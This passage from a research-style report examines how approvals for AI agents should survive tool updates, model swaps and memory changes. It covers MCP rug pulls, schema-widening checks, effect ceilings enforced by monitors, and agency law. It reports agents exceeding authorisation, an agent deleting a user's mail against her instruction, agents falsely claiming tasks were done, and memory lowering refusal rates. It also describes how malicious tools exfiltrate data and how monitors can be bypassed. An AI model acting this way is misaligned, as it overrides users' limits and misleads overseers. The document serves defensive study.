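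The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI) adds signatures to this. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (*ETDI*, 2025) designed it partly to stop "rug pulls", in which a provider gets approval for a harmless tool and then changes it. The provider uses a private key to sign each definition, including a version number and a list of the permissions the tool needs. The client checks the signature with the matching public key. Once the user approves, the client stores the version number, the permissions and the hash. The user must approve the tool again if the version number changes or if the text changes under the old number.

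The signature keeps outsiders from passing off an altered tool as the provider's. But the provider can sign any change, so if it rewrites version 1.0 without changing the version number, only the stored hash reveals the change. *Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI)*, a design document for the system, also has the client ask for approval again when a tool's permissions expand.

Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that providers would have to manage their keys, that the system only helps if many providers and clients adopt it, and that the approval prompts would need careful design. The system also treats a corrected typo like any other change, because it alters the tool's definition.

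*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry, where people publish servers for others to install. It found that the registry stores no tool definitions, so a client that pins them has to keep its own copy. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or address between versions. In 370 cases the remote address had moved to a different host under the same registry name. Some of those operators may just have changed hosting company, but either way the protocol doesn't notify users who had already installed the server.

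Kraishan also found that servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a high-severity security warning. The warnings came from an automated scanner, however, and only 56% of those Kraishan checked by hand were real problems, which weakens this evidence.

### An update that broke nothing

A tool update can need the user's approval even if it doesn't break existing uses, though breakage is what developers usually worry about. Desktop Commander, a server that lets an agent run commands on the user's computer, provides an example.

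In version 0.1.34, its tool `execute_command` accepted a command and a time limit, and rejected any other input. Version 0.1.35 added a third input, `shell`, which accepted any text. A shell is the program that interprets a command. Every old call still worked, so the compatibility rule would not have required the client to ask for a new approval. But the agent could now choose the shell, and the same command can do different things in different shells. If a user had restricted commands based on what they do in one shell, that restriction no longer reliably limited what the agent could run.

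Ameur and colleagues call an input "authority-bearing" if its value can change what an action affects, where data goes, whose account the agent acts for, or how the action runs. `shell` and the recipient of an email both qualify, but a limit on the number of search results doesn't. They also exclude free content, such as the body of a message. Excluding content is reasonable for deciding what a tool can do, but it wouldn't protect the office worker whose calendar assistant puts a medical appointment into a report.

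Their two definitions use sets. Write *S* for the old input schema, *S′* for the new one, and [*S*] for the set of all calls that *S* accepts. An update is **backward compatible** if

[*S*] ⊆ [*S′*]

In words, the new schema accepts every call that the old one accepted. Now let *K* be the authority-bearing inputs, and let π*ₖ*[*S*] be the set of all combinations of values that those inputs can take in calls that *S* accepts. An update is **non-amplifying** if

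π*ₖ*[*S′*] ⊆ π*ₖ*[*S*]

In words, the authority-bearing inputs can't take any combination of values that the old schema ruled out.

The two inclusions run in opposite directions. An update is compatible if the agent can still make every call it could make before, and non-amplifying if it gives the agent no new power that matters. Before the Desktop Commander update, `shell` could only be "not given", and afterwards it could be any text. The update was compatible because the set of accepted calls grew, but it was also amplifying because the set of possible values for `shell` grew. An update can also break old calls without adding any power, for example by making an optional input compulsory.

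The definition covers combinations of inputs because checking each input separately can miss a change. Suppose a tool requires a file's ID or its full path, so a call can omit either one but not both. If an update drops this requirement, each input still has the same possible values, but a call can now omit both and leave the server to decide which file to act on.

### How SchemaCaps applies the widening rule

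SchemaCaps is a program that sits between the agent and the server and checks each updated tool. If the update is non-amplifying, the approval carries over without asking the user. Otherwise, SchemaCaps hides the tool from the model and refuses calls to it until the user decides. The user can approve the new version, refuse it, or approve it with a restriction, such as allowing only one shell.

By default, SchemaCaps treats every input as authority-bearing unless the client's own list marks it as harmless. The client keeps this list because a dishonest server operator would label every input harmless. SchemaCaps also requires a new approval when the server's identity changes, when a tool stops claiming to be read-only, and when the program can't tell whether one schema includes the other.

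Ameur and colleagues also tried guessing from their names which inputs were authority-bearing, but they don't use this method as the default. Although it would have led to fewer questions, a quarter of the inputs it flagged were not authority-bearing, and it missed at least 40% of those that were, including one called `saveScript`.

An operator might try to get around the rule with two updates. The first lets the tool accept inputs that its schema doesn't list. The second adds one of those inputs to the schema, such as an address that receives a copy of every report. The second update looks harmless by itself, since the tool already accepted any input. SchemaCaps asks the user to approve the first update. More generally, if each update made without asking the user stays within the previous version's limits, the last version stays within the limits that the user approved. Ameur and colleagues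 proved this with a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

The proof assumes that the software compares each pair of schemas correctly, which is harder to guarantee. In a test on 600 artificial updates, 330 of them amplifying, an earlier version of SchemaCaps let 27 amplifying updates through without asking for approval. The corrected version let none through, while a compatibility check let 272 through. The corrected version also asked for approval on 123 of the 270 non-amplifying updates.

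### How often each rule would ask

Ameur and colleagues then compared the rules on real software. They installed 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026, and compared each release with the next one in their sample. They found 1,197 cases where a tool's input schema had changed. Of these changes, 580 were backward compatible, and 412 of the 580 widened at least one input. At least 76 added or widened an input that the researchers judged authority-bearing.

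| Rule | New approvals for existing tools | Changes it lets through silently |
|---|---|---|
| Pin the whole definition | 2,004 | None that appear in the definition |
| Pin the input schema only | 1,197 | New descriptions and titles |
| Widening (SchemaCaps) | 645 | New descriptions and titles, and schema changes that add no new values |
| Compatibility | 617 | New descriptions and titles, and all 580 compatible schema changes |

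These figures leave out 907 newly added tools, which need an approval under every rule in the table.

The widening and compatibility rules would lead to similar numbers of questions for the user, but often about different updates. At least 323 of the 617 questions under the compatibility rule concerned updates that broke old calls without letting the agent do anything new. Broken calls are for the developer to fix and have nothing to do with the user's permission. The compatibility rule would also have missed all 412 updates that let the agent do something new without breaking old calls. For almost the same number of questions, the widening rule is clearly better at finding the updates that bear on consent.

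It may still ask users too many questions. Only 76 of the 412 compatible widenings definitely involved an authority-bearing input, so many of the questions would probably have been about inputs that few users care about. Ameur and colleagues did not test this on users, and they warn that 645 questions could still lead people to approve without reading.

The serious cases were also concentrated in a few servers. The name-based method flagged 84 compatible changes, all in six servers, and none in the official reference servers. Two of the six accounted for 62 of the changes. One of those two, which automates mobile phones, had added two file-path inputs to 37 tools. The researchers chose the official servers and the most downloaded third-party ones they could run without real accounts, and excluded remote servers. The pilot shows that popular tools do widen in this way, but because the sample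 was not random, it does not show how common this is across all servers.

### The rules applied to the mail tool

The differences are easier to see with the calendar assistant's `mail_report` tool. Suppose that its schema limits recipients to company addresses and rejects any input it doesn't list. The operator might then make any of these updates:

| Update | Full pinning | Schema pinning | Compatibility | Widening |
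|---|---|---|---|---|
| The schema allows any address | Ask | Ask | Don't ask | Ask |
| The tool stops accepting attachments | Ask | Ask | Ask | Don't ask |
| The description changes from "a colleague" to "anyone" | Ask | Don't ask | Don't ask | Don't ask |
| The operator corrects a typo in the description | Ask | Don't ask | Don't ask | Don't ask |
| The operator changes the code but not the definition | Don't ask | Don't ask | Don't ask | Don't ask |

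SchemaCaps ignores descriptions, so it misses the changed one. This is a weakness, because the words "a colleague" were the best evidence of what the worker had agreed to. Ameur and colleagues accept this weakness so that SchemaCaps asks less often. A client could use the widening rule for inputs and pinning for descriptions, but in the pilot this would have added at least 807 questions, an unknown share of them about typos.

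The original approval may also cover a wider schema, since the worker may have assumed from the start that the tool could send mail to clients. The software prompts for a new approval because it can't detect what the worker assumed.

### What products do

On September 30, 2026, Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight products to see what happens when an approved tool's schema widens. They ran four, read the source code of VS Code, and relied on documentation for Claude Code, Claude Desktop and the code editor Cursor. To test the four they ran, they built a server whose `read_file` tool changed mid-session. The tool dropped a restriction on which files it could read and gained an input called `webhookUrl`, but kept its name and description.

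None of the six products whose behaviour could be determined asked for a new approval. The official MCP toolkits for TypeScript and Python, which developers use to build clients, sent the widened call. VS Code ties an approval to the tool's name, so the approval still applies after the tool changes. Claude Code's documentation describes the same approach. Vercel's AI toolkit has a check that reports any change, but developers have to turn it on. The security scanner mcp-scan compared only tool descriptions, and later versions dropped that comparison. The documentation for Claude Desktop and Cursor doesn't cover this case.

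Claude Code still doesn't seem to ask for approval again when an MCP tool's definition changes. Anthropic's release notes for October 30 to November 10, 2026 list many changes to permissions, but none that adds this.

ChatGPT, which the survey did not cover, is stricter in company workspaces. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, an administrator approves a server for the whole workspace, and ChatGPT then works from a "frozen" snapshot of its tools and their inputs. If the operator changes a tool, the administrator sees the differences and decides whether to publish them. Until then, the old calls may still work, for example if the operator only added an optional input. New actions stay off by default.

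This is close to pinning, except that an administrator gives the new approval for everyone, whether or not the worker agrees. OpenAI also doesn't notify administrators that an update is waiting, so some will find out only when a tool stops working.

OpenAI handles plugins for the general public in a similar way. On its developer forum, jbrodriguez asked why a changed description wasn't appearing (*How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*). The answer was that ChatGPT keeps a reviewed snapshot, and developers must submit a new version for review if they change a tool's name, description or schema. Users don't take part in that review.

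### When the definition stays the same

All these rules compare definitions, so none of them detects an update that changes only the code behind the tool. Bhatt and colleagues' own example of a rug pull is Daily Wallpaper, a tool that fetches a new picture for the user's desktop every day. Weeks after the user approves it, the provider keeps the version number at 1.0 but changes the code on the server so that the tool also searches the user's documents for financial files and uploads them.

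ETDI partly addresses this. A definition can include a hash of the tool's "API contract", a document that specifies which requests the service behind the tool accepts and how it replies. If the contract changes, the hash changes, and the user has to approve the tool again. But the contract doesn't cover everything the code does with the data, so the provider of Daily Wallpaper could start uploading files without changing the contract.

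If a tool runs on the user's own machine, the client can pin the software version as well as the definition, but even this may not keep the tool's behaviour constant. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, sent identical requests to 59 tools on 16 real servers eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses although the version number stayed the same. Three of these were weather tools whose content had been legitimately updated, and one recommended pages from Amazon's technical documentation. The other three changed after the researchers reinstalled the same version, because the new installation included a newer release of another software library, which worded its error messages differently. The researchers found no sign of malice in any of the seven.

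ProbeID is a proposal to test what a tool does instead of trusting its definition. When someone first approves the tool, ProbeID sends it up to 512 test requests and records the replies. Later it sends a random selection of the same requests and refuses the tool if the new replies differ too much from the recorded ones. The selection has to be secret, or a dishonest operator could give the old replies to the test requests and new ones to everything else.

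The chance of catching a change depends on how much of the tool's behaviour has changed. If a tool now gives different answers to a fraction φ of requests, then *m* random tests include at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − φ)*ᵐ*

With 64 tests, a change that affects one request in twenty shows up about 96% of the time. If it affects one request in a million, even 512 tests will find it only about once in 2,000 attempts. One different reply may not be enough to flag a change, because some tools' replies vary naturally and the software has to allow for that. In one experiment, ProbeID with its original thresholds missed changes that affected one request in twenty on 14 of 22 tools, even when it used every test it had.

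Chen and colleagues also tried ProbeID with an agent working on 16 tasks, after replacing some of the agent's tools with altered copies. The agent received wrong data in 15 tasks without the checks and in nine with them. All the remaining errors came from two tools that passed every check because the test requests never triggered the altered behaviour. The benchmark's own success score was perfect in every case, so it did not reveal the wrong data.

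This approach would be less useful for the calendar assistant. Testing `mail_report` means sending mail, so the operator would have to provide a safe copy of the tool to test, and the copy might not behave like the real one. ProbeID also checks only the tool's replies. A tool that mailed each report to the right colleague but secretly sent it to a stranger too would pass if it still replied "sent".

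Waiting before accepting an update can help too. GitHub (2026) reports that VS Code now waits two hours before automatically installing a new version of an extension, which gives people time to notice and report a malicious one. But a remote tool has no installation to delay, because its code runs on a server, where the operator can change it at any time.

The most reliable protection is a limit that the tool's operator doesn't control. If the company's mail system rejects outside recipients and the tool has no other way to send mail, the report stays inside the company however the operator changes the code. This limit prevents the harm the worker most wanted to avoid, though it doesn't detect the change.

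### Silent changes without an attacker

Much of this work is about dishonest operators, but an ordinary update can do harm too. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built small simulated calendar, task-list and mail services. After an agent completed a task, such as scheduling a meeting, they changed one detail of the service without announcing it and gave the agent a similar task.

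In one case, the calendar renamed its participant field from `attendees` to `guests`. The agent received the new definition, which listed `guests`, but still wrote `attendees` because that had worked before. The calendar accepted the request, ignored the unknown field, and saved a meeting with no participants. The agent told the user that it had scheduled the meeting. An agent that had never used the calendar read the definition and correctly used `guests`.

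This happened across the six models that Xu and colleagues tested. When the tool's definition listed the new fields or values, agents with outdated experience succeeded in 49% of tasks. In other tests, a number's meaning changed, a change that the documentation left out. Agents with no experience succeeded in 63% of those tasks, often because their default guess was right, while agents with outdated experience succeeded in 23%. When the documentation was complete, the agent reported that the task was done in 347 of the 348 failed runs.

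The services were artificial and several of the models were small and fast, so these rates may not apply to the best agents in daily use. Qwen3.8-Flash checked the result after every change it made and nearly always corrected itself. But this kind of change could easily occur in real services. Across the documentation for the task manager Todoist and two MCP servers for it, priority 1 is the highest in some places and priority 4 in others.

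A new approval from the user wouldn't solve this problem. A client that pinned the calendar tool would have noticed the renamed field and asked the user to approve the change. The user would probably have agreed, since the new name is harmless, and the agent could still have gone on writing the old name, `attendees`. Telling the agent about the update didn't help much either. When the documentation was complete, adding a version number and an update notice raised success only from 46% to 50%.

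Placing an instruction to read the documentation right next to the request raised success to 99% when the documentation contained the answer, but success stayed at about 25% when it didn't. Having the agent check what the service had saved and correct any mistake was more dependable. This raised success to 91% with complete documentation and 69% without it, although the agent needed more than twice as many model calls.

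Checking afterwards works for a calendar entry, which the agent can edit, but it works less well for mail. Suppose `mail_report` uses 1 for "save as draft" and 2 for "send", and the operator swaps the two numbers without changing the tool's definition. The agent, still following the old numbering, sends a report that the worker wanted to read first. If it checks the result, it will find the mistake only after the report has gone out.

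## When a changed agent keeps or loses its approval

Suppose the office worker looks at the calendar assistant again after six months. The vendor has replaced its model, and its memory holds half a year of notes. It has taught itself to attach files and now hands the writing to a sub-agent. The mail tool's definition hasn't changed, so none of the rules for changed tools would trigger a new approval. The assistant still has the same name and permissions, but the worker might reasonably ask whether it is still the assistant they approved.

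### Is it the same agent?

Software can identify an agent by its name or by its exact contents. Checking only the name is too loose, since the assistant has kept its name while everything behind it has changed. Checking the exact contents is too strict, because a grant tied to a hash of the whole agent would lapse whenever the assistant saved a note.

Identity is also the wrong test when nothing in the agent has changed. The assistant that moved from saving drafts to sending mail was the same agent throughout, so an identity test would have left its approval in place. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives another example. An agent spends the 100 units it was authorised to spend, and its operator then restores an earlier version that is byte-for-byte identical to the original. If authority came with identity, the restored agent could spend another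 100 units. Zhu and Wang therefore treat it as a new agent that needs its own authorisation, and restoring it does not reset the spent budget.

Like a patient's consent to research, the worker's approval probably applies more to a role than to whoever fills it. Whether the change affects how the new assistant uses the worker's permission matters more than whether it is "the same" assistant.

### What each change does to an agent's behaviour

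**A replacement model** may judge differently what its user has allowed. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 286 tasks and counted the runs in which the agent did something its user had not authorised. The rate ranged from 15.4% to 23.7% across the models. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate also differed between harnesses, the software around the model, from 13.5% in one to 18.9% in another, so updating that software can also change how often an agent exceeds its authorisation.

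**Accumulated memory** can change an agent's behaviour while its model stays the same. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), seven models saved lessons from harmless web and household tasks and were then given harmful requests. In all three tests, every model carried out more of the harmful requests with the lessons in memory than without them. On a set of harmful browsing tasks, the share GPT-4o carried out rose from 37% to 50%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's share rose from 17% to 23%.

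In a second experiment, GPT-4o carried out 51% of the harmful browsing tasks with saved lessons, but only 38% when the researchers replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length, so longer prompts did not explain the effect. Zhao and colleagues think it occurs because lessons from completed tasks describe how to complete them but rarely when to stop. Saving examples of refusals helped, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks.

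*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect in a coding agent. The agent refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests before it saved strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming problems, and 54.4% afterwards. Telling it to treat its memories as reference material raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

They also ran a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings.

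Both groups used models released in 2024 and 2025 and tests designed to bring out unsafe behaviour, so their figures don't show how often a calendar assistant would go wrong. But they are good evidence that learning from even harmless work can change how an agent uses the same permissions.

**A learned skill** can be harmless where the agent learned it and harmful elsewhere. Shao and colleagues describe an agent that wrote a tool to remove personal details, such as names and telephone numbers, from customer data. When the agent later used it on medical records, the tool left in ages and postal codes, which can identify a patient. The calendar assistant's routine for attaching related documents carries a similar risk. It worked well for agendas, but for a budget meeting it might attach a salary spreadsheet.

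**A new sub-agent** can bring a different model, memory and instructions all at once. Zhang and Zhang argue that permission to create a sub-agent doesn't allow the sub-agent to do everything its parent may do. It should receive only what its part of the task needs. A sub-agent that writes the weekly report needs the appointments but not the mail tool.

Any of these changes may turn out to be harmless, so an approval that lapsed after every one would be useless. But it would be unsafe to keep the approval in force through all of them.

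### The transition envelope and the effect ceiling

Zhang and Zhang propose fixing two limits when the user gives the grant. The **transition envelope** lists the kinds of change that leave the grant in force. The **effect ceiling**, written *B*, is the set of all outside effects the agent may ever have under the grant. A monitor that the agent can't alter enforces both.

At any moment the agent holds some part of *B*, called its active authority, *P*. The software running the agent can propose a new set of powers as the work changes, and the monitor then calculates

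*P* = *P*(proposed) ∩ *B*

The symbol ∩ means "whatever is in both sets". If the proposal covers mail to colleagues and clients, and the ceiling covers only mail to colleagues, the agent can write only to colleagues. It can give up powers freely, but it can gain them only if it also meets a condition set in the grant, such as a run of successful tasks. Only a new approval from the user can change *B*.

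If the agent changes in a way that is not on the envelope's list, the monitor suspends the grant before the agent's next outside action, even if everything the agent plans to do is under the ceiling. In the terms used for consent, the ceiling limits the approval's scope, and the envelope sets a condition on the whole approval.

The worker's grant might look like this:

- **Ceiling:** read the work calendar, save drafts, send mail to colleagues, and attach files from the meetings folder.
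- **Active at the start:** everything in the ceiling except sending.
- **Envelope:** the grant survives new versions of the same vendor's model, updates to the two tools, new memories, and skills that the assistant learns from its own work.

The two limits then treat the changes as follows:

| Change | Is it in the envelope? | Are the effects under the ceiling? | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|---|
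| (a) The mail tool starts accepting outside addresses | Yes | No | Blocks outside mail and allows the rest |
| (b) The vendor installs a newer version of its model | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| (b) The vendor switches to another company's model | No | Yes | Suspends the grant |
| (c) The assistant learns to attach files | Yes | Only for the meetings folder | Blocks other attachments |
| (d) The assistant moves from drafting to sending | No | Yes | Suspends the grant before the first report goes out |
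| A sub-agent starts writing the reports | No | Yes | Suspends the grant |

In (d), a monitor that compared versions of the agent would find no difference. The envelope still catches the change, because Zhang and Zhang treat a new stage of the task as a transition like any other. If the worker had included that transition in the envelope, the assistant could have started sending without asking again, but only to colleagues and only after meeting the condition for gaining powers.

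Suspending the whole grant seems too harsh in this case. The worker's permission to save drafts is still valid, yet drafting would stop too until the worker replied. A product could instead keep the assistant from sending and let it continue drafting.

The new version of the vendor's model may mention a medical appointment in a report to a colleague. Neither limit would stop this, because the change is within the envelope and the report is emailed to a permitted recipient. The worker would do better to keep medical appointments in a calendar the assistant can't read.

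### What the ceiling guarantees

Zhang and Zhang prove that no change in the agent can produce a protected effect outside every ceiling the user has issued. This "non-amplification theorem" has four assumptions:

1. Every protected effect passes through the monitor.
2. An action's real effects are never wider than the effects the monitor checked.
3. All active authority, including a sub-agent's, is contained in a ceiling that the user issued.
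4. The agent can't alter the monitor.

The proof is short. Write Req for the effects that the monitor checks when the agent requests an action, and Eff for the effects that the action really has. Then

Eff ⊆ Req ⊆ *P* ⊆ *B*

where ⊆ means "is contained in". The real effects are among those the monitor checked, by assumption 2. The monitor allows an action only if those effects are within the active authority, and the active authority is within the ceiling. So the real effects are within the ceiling too. Since every protected effect passes through the monitor, the same reasoning covers all of them, however often the agent has changed.

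The second assumption is the hardest to meet. Zhang and Zhang imagine a coding agent with permission to run tests on the user's machine. Its software loads a new network service without notifying the monitor, and the test program then starts sending its output to an outside server. The monitor receives a request to run a local test and allows it, so data leaves the machine on every run. The calendar assistant would have the same problem if the mail tool secretly copied each report to a stranger, unless the company's mail system blocked the copy.

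Even when all four assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't prove that an action serves the user's purpose or keeps information private. For example, reading a secret file and sending a message may each be under the ceiling, but an agent that does both can put the secret in the message.

The theorem also concerns which effects occur and doesn't add up their amounts across agents. Zhu and Wang describe an agent that may spend 100 units and creates two successors. If each inherits the full grant, they can spend 200 together while each stays within its limit. The successors can also combine different powers, such as when one can read sensitive data and the other can send messages outside.

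Zhu and Wang propose a central ledger that divides the remaining budget among an agent's successors and retires the old agent in the same step that activates the new ones. If someone revokes the original authority, every agent whose authority depends on it also loses its own. Their prototype gave the right result in 32 prepared cases, but they have not shown how it would work in a large population of real agents.

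Zhang and Zhang did not measure anything in deployed systems. They suggest measuring how often old grants persist after a change, how often agents then exceed what the user first allowed, how often harmless changes suspend a grant, and how often users would have to approve again. Without those figures, the theorem is a good reason to want a ceiling, but it doesn't show that an envelope would be tolerable in practice.

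### Other ways to decide that an approval is out of date

Zhou (*Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, 2026) proposes giving each agent a certificate tied to its model and a hash of its tools. Suppose an agent with a certificate for writing and testing code adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. The hash of its tools no longer matches the one in the certificate, so the agent loses access until a person or organisation authorises it again.

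Zhou leaves memory and preferences out of the certificate, arguing that tools determine which actions are possible and memory only influences which ones the agent chooses. This keeps the certificate from lapsing every day, but it also means that Shao and colleagues' coding agent would have kept a valid certificate while its refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points. For closed-source tools, the certificate covers only the public description, so it also doesn't reflect changes to the code behind them.

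*Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) applies a similar idea when one agent accepts the terms of a service that another agent runs. The calling agent records its acceptance together with a hash of its model, its list of tools, and settings that affect its reasoning, such as its standing instructions. It may have to accept again if the service changes its terms, the hash changes, or the agent starts acting for a different person. Services can choose which changes to the terms or the hash require a new acceptance, so one that handles money might require it after either kind of change.

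In this scheme the agent, not the user, gives the new consent. That may be sensible for a service's terms, which a new model might interpret differently. But it wouldn't show whether the user still approves of the agent, because the changed agent would be renewing its own permission. The service also can't verify the hash, since the calling agent reports it. Kadaboina leaves open which changes are important enough to require new consent. For now, any change that alters the hash does, even a small edit to the instructions.

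*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* starts from the evidence that justified the agent's authority, and distinguishes whether that evidence is still valid from whether it still applies. Suppose a firm tests a trading agent in calm markets and lets it trade by itself. Then the market is severely disrupted, though neither the agent nor the firm's policy has changed. The test results are still a true record of what the agent did, but they are now a poor guide to what it will do. The authorization system might then lower the agent's trading limit, require a person to approve each order, or let the agent only recommend trades.

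This matters most for actions that have been approved but not yet carried out. Each time the agent's authority changes, the system moves to a new numbered "epoch". An order might receive approval in epoch 41 and join a queue. Before it reaches the broker, the test results stop applying, the agent's limit falls, and epoch 42 begins. The last checkpoint on the way to the broker then rejects the order because its approval belongs to epoch 41, and the agent must request authorisation again.

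The framework handles learning in the same way. What an agent may do after changing itself depends on evidence about the agent as it is now, so having the same identity isn't enough to keep its authority. New evidence can restore lost authority, but only up to a ceiling set by a person. The author has tested the design only in simulated trading.

A month of good reports on the calendar assistant's handling of routine meetings would be valid evidence, but it might not apply to a week of confidential talks about redundancies. The system could detect this mismatch only if someone had recorded that the evidence came from routine meetings.

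The designs differ in which changes they would catch:

| Design | New model | New memories | Move from drafting to sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou's certificate | Yes | No | No |
| Kadaboina's hash | Yes | No, unless the agent's settings change | No |
| Evidence that still applies | If the evidence depended on the old model | If the evidence depended on the old memory | If the evidence covered only drafts |
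| Transition envelope | If the envelope excludes it | If the envelope excludes them | If the envelope excludes it |

The certificate and the hash are easier to automate because the software only has to compare two values. The other two designs can cover more, but only if somebody thinks of the relevant change beforehand.

### Limits that exist only as instructions

Many users set no ceiling and only tell the agent what not to do. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the agent apparently lost the instruction to wait while compressing her large inbox to fit its working memory. It began deleting mail, and she couldn't stop it from her phone. A ceiling that excluded deletion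 would have stayed in force, because the monitor stores it outside the model's memory.

To measure this kind of overstepping, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called AuthorizationBench. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent had done something its user had not authorised, and turned them into 286 tasks. In one task, the user lets the agent consult a programming forum, and the agent might also post there from the user's account. Only the instructions set limits, because the software didn't block the unauthorised action. The agent could always finish the task without taking that action.

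The tests covered four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination.

Agents that were better at finishing tasks were no better at respecting limits. Of the runs that completed the task, 19.1% included an unauthorised action. More reasoning made almost no difference overall, as the rate of overstepping was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. In matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when they encountered planted malicious instructions (17.6%), so protection against attackers would leave much of the problem unsolved.

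The rate was lower in runs where the agent consulted the user before finishing, at 14.0% against 21.6% in the others. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for model, harness, effort and subject area. Asking probably helps, but agents may also have asked more often in tasks where the limit was easier to notice. The simulated user also always answered and always refused unauthorised proposals, which a busy person might not do.

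The tasks came from known cases of overstepping, so 19.2% is not the rate in everyday use. It does show that an instruction alone is too weak to protect anything the user would hate to lose. Each run used the same model and harness throughout, so a check for a new model would have caught none of these actions.

A ceiling would catch only some of them. It could stop the forum post by excluding posts from the user's account. But suppose a user lets an agent delete mail on most days, and today asks only for suggestions. The ceiling permits deletion, so to block it today the monitor would also have to interpret the request. Zhang and Zhang allow for a check of whether an action serves the user's goal, but that check requires a judgement about meaning, and their theorem doesn't depend on the check.

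### Whether users can understand a ceiling

The main objection to a ceiling is that the user still has to understand it. If the worker clicks past a list of effects as quickly as past a list of tools, they will still be approving something they haven't understood. The ceiling will limit the damage, but it will hardly reflect the worker's decision.

One reply is that people can understand effects more easily than tools. A ceiling such as "Nothing leaves the company" requires no technical knowledge, and its meaning stays the same when the assistant gains new tools. A list of tools goes out of date with each addition, and a name like `mail_report` doesn't show who can receive the report. If informed consent requires people to understand the kinds of action they are permitting, a ceiling at least describes those kinds directly.

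This reply is plausible for simple effects, though Zhang and Zhang don't support it with evidence from users. It is weaker where effects combine, since the worker may approve reading the calendar and mailing colleagues without noticing that the two together can reveal a client's name. Some effects are also described in technical terms, such as Zhang and Zhang's "outbound network transmission", that would mean little to most office workers.

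The envelope is harder to defend in this way because the worker who sets it has to decide whether the approval should still apply after a memory update or a change of harness. The worker then has to consider how the agent works, which a list of effects was supposed to make unnecessary.

Somebody must also decide how high to set the ceiling, since a high one guarantees little and a low one keeps interrupting useful work. Zhang and Zhang have no general method and leave the choice to product presets, company policies or the rules of a particular task. Presets can give users a real choice if there are only a few and they differ in ways people care about, but a single default mostly reflects what the vendor wanted. It would make sense for specialists to write the envelope and for users to decide the few effects that matter most to them, such as who can receive their mail and whether the assistant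 may delete anything.

### Authority earned by good performance

The calendar assistant began sending reports itself after a month of its drafts had gone out without a correction. Many guides to managing agents recommend giving an agent more freedom this way as it proves reliable. Zhang and Zhang don't object to this below the ceiling, but they argue that no amount of good performance should raise the ceiling.

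They argue in part that an agent can produce the evidence in its own favour. Suppose an assistant that drafts emails may send them to colleagues after 50 successful tasks, and to anyone after 50 more. An attacker who controls the assistant can have it behave well for 100 tasks to gain permission to mail anyone. If the agent can always earn the next step, then even on the first day the user is guaranteed only the limit at the top step. To guarantee a stricter limit, some step has to depend on something the agent can't bring about itself, such as an independent audit or the user's signature.

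Even an accurate track record can be a poor guide to how an agent will behave later. Yue's agent worked properly for weeks on a small test inbox before it began deleting her real mail. Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent was stable for dozens of rounds until a single rewarded refund changed its behaviour. Success at ordinary tasks is also weak evidence of how an agent will react to a web page containing hidden instructions.

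Being reliable also doesn't give an agent permission to act. A neighbour who has borrowed a car ten times and always returned it undamaged still has to ask before taking it again, even though the owner has good reason to say yes. Likewise, the worker may trust the assistant's writing completely and still want to see each report before colleagues do.

An agent's performance can, however, activate a power the user has already agreed to. The worker might say at the start, "After 20 drafts without a correction, send the reports to colleagues yourself." Sending is then already under the ceiling, and the record only determines when it begins. The permission comes from the worker's original choice, which is informed only if the worker expects the assistant to reach that point. The record is good evidence only if the worker reads the drafts, since unread drafts would go uncorrected too.

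Powers earned in this way tend to accumulate, because a good record doesn't expire. Zhang and Zhang suggest withdrawing any power the agent hasn't used for a while. This reduces what can go wrong on an ordinary day but doesn't reduce the most an attacker could do, since an agent that has earned a power once can earn it again.

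## How law treats an approval after the approved thing changes

Courts have long had to decide when one person's authority to act for another ends. Legislators and regulators have since faced similar questions about personal data, electronic documents and medical devices. Some of the resulting rules end an approval when circumstances change enough, some list the changes that require a new notice or consent, and others let a company get changes approved in advance. Few of these rules were written for a saved permission like the calendar assistant's, but each shows a way to handle changes after an approval.

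### Approvals that lapse when circumstances change

In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. For example, a broker who buys silver for a client is the client's agent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the US rules. The Restatement isn't a statute, but American courts often follow it.

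Under section 3.09, an agent's authority ends, even if the principal hasn't revoked it, when something happens from which the agent "should reasonably conclude that the principal no longer would assent". In an example from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Implied Termination* (2016), a principal wants an agent to buy silver, and then the price doubles overnight. The agent could reasonably infer that the authority has ended or is on hold.

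This test depends on what the principal would want, so the size of a change isn't decisive. The calendar assistant's vendor could replace the whole model without giving anyone a reason to think the worker would object. But if the mail tool's operator deleted the one line of code that checks for outside addresses, the assistant would have a very good reason to think the worker would object. The test is also objective, so a broker who carelessly missed the news about silver has still lost the authority to buy it.

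Under Section 2.01, an agent has actual authority only if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants the action. An earlier approval counts only as evidence of what the principal wants when the agent acts.

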